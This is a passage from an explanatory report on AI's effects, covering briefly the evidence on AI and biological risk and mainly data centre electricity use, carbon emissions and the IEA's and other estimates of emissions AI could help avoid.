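Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern in a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Practical work slows both attackers and defenders, though attackers can skip safety tests and regulatory review. An attacker has less to gain against a country that gets treatments to people quickly. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026)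 develops this idea into a strategy for the United States.

So far, AI has probably raised biological risk slightly and moved the main obstacle from finding information towards getting materials and doing the practical work. The evidence is mixed. Computer-based trials found a large effect, the main laboratory trial found no significant one, and estimates in expert surveys range from no increase to a fivefold one. The record of real outbreaks can't yet show which is right, because even if the risk of a human-caused epidemic were 1.5% a year, there would be a 96% chance of none in three years.

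### AI's electricity and its emissions

The evidence on electricity is much firmer. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption at those built mainly for AI grew by 50%. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

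The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. But people are giving AI much bigger tasks, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. For the next few years, shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections will limit how fast data centres can grow.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) estimates that generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. The estimate covers all data centre work, including email and video streaming, so AI's share is smaller. It excludes emissions from backup generators and chip manufacturing.

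Data centres used roughly 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and emitted 180 million tonnes, or 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, they would have emitted about 210 million tonnes in 2025 and would emit 410 million in 2030. The IEA expects cleaner electricity to limit their emissions to about 300 million tonnes in 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). New gas turbines built beside data centres would raise emissions.

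### Modelled savings

AI can also reduce emissions by finding methane leaks, running factories and power stations more efficiently, and adjusting the heating in buildings. The IEA estimates that if companies and households widely adopted existing applications, they would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. That is around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025).

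The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues reached a much higher figure in *Green and intelligent* (2025), estimating that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035 in just three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. These savings exceed their estimate of AI's own emissions, 400 to 1,600 million tonnes. Their total is higher than the IEA's partly because they assume that AI will speed up the spread of low-carbon products, whereas the IEA counts better use of existing equipment. More than half of the savings at the top of their range come from food and depend on AI improving substitutes for meat and dairy and on people choosing to eat them.

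In a 2026 report for environmental groups, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims that AI would benefit the climate. Only about a quarter cited published academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. Most of the claimed benefits came from older, smaller kinds of machine learning, not from the chatbots and image generators behind much of the growth in data centres. This weakens the argument that the savings justify the electricity those data centres use, since a factory can improve its cement kiln without generative AI. But newer AI might still help by speeding up research on batteries or materials, which the IEA's estimate leaves out.

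### What adoption would deliver

The IEA warns that nothing now under way would ensure widespread adoption, and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Missing data, regulation and a shortage of skills stand in the way. Rebound effects would also cancel some of the savings, for example if cheap self-driving cars draw passengers away from trains.

The table compares the emissions savings the IEA considers possible in 2035 with the 300 million tonnes it expects data centres to emit. The assumption that rebound effects cancel a quarter of the savings is purely illustrative.

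| Share of the possible savings achieved | Savings before rebound (million tonnes) | Savings after rebound | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 53 | Up by about 250 |
| 29% | 406 | 305 | About zero |
| 50% | 700 | 525 | Down by 225 |
| 100% | 1,400 | 1,050 | Down by 750 |

On these assumptions, AI would have to achieve a little under a third of its possible emissions savings to offset data centres' emissions. In the IEA's high-growth case, where data centres emit roughly 470 million tonnes, it would have to achieve about 45%. This comparison overstates AI's emissions because it attributes all data-centre emissions to AI.

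Even complete adoption would change the climate very little by itself. Cutting emissions by 750 million tonnes a year for ten years would avoid about 0.003°C of warming. Cuts matching the upper estimate from Stern and colleagues would avoid roughly 0.02°C, before accounting for AI's own emissions.

Experience so far suggests that it is easier to find ways to cut emissions than to get anyone to act on them. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites and AI to spot large methane leaks, and alerts the governments and companies responsible. In 2024 it reported that they had responded substantively to only about 1% of roughly 1,200 alerts. The response rate rose to 12% the following year.

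Airlines face a similar choice over contrails, the heat-trapping trails of ice cloud behind aircraft. In 2023, Google and American Airlines used AI forecasts to reroute 70 test flights and cut contrails by 54%. The rerouted flights burned about 2% more fuel. The airline pays for that fuel itself, so free-riding is an obstacle here too.

Growth can outweigh efficiency gains, as it has at Google's data centres. In 2016 the company reported that DeepMind's AI had cut the energy used for cooling them by up to 40%, but Google's total emissions rose by 48% between 2019 and 2023, largely because of data centres and its supply chain. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA sees the same imbalance across the energy sector in 2026.

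Other forces will probably matter more than AI. Kauf (2026) concludes in an IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI*, that energy policy and technology will shape energy demand more than any economic boom from AI. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the agency's latest outlook also describes how the Hormuz crisis is speeding up the switch to electricity.

AI has therefore probably raised emissions slightly so far, by at most a few tens of millions of tonnes a year at the recent pace of growth. Meters record the extra electricity use, but nobody has measured the total savings. Trials and models both indicate that AI can save energy in particular places, but the models' large totals assume a level of adoption that field data don't yet show.
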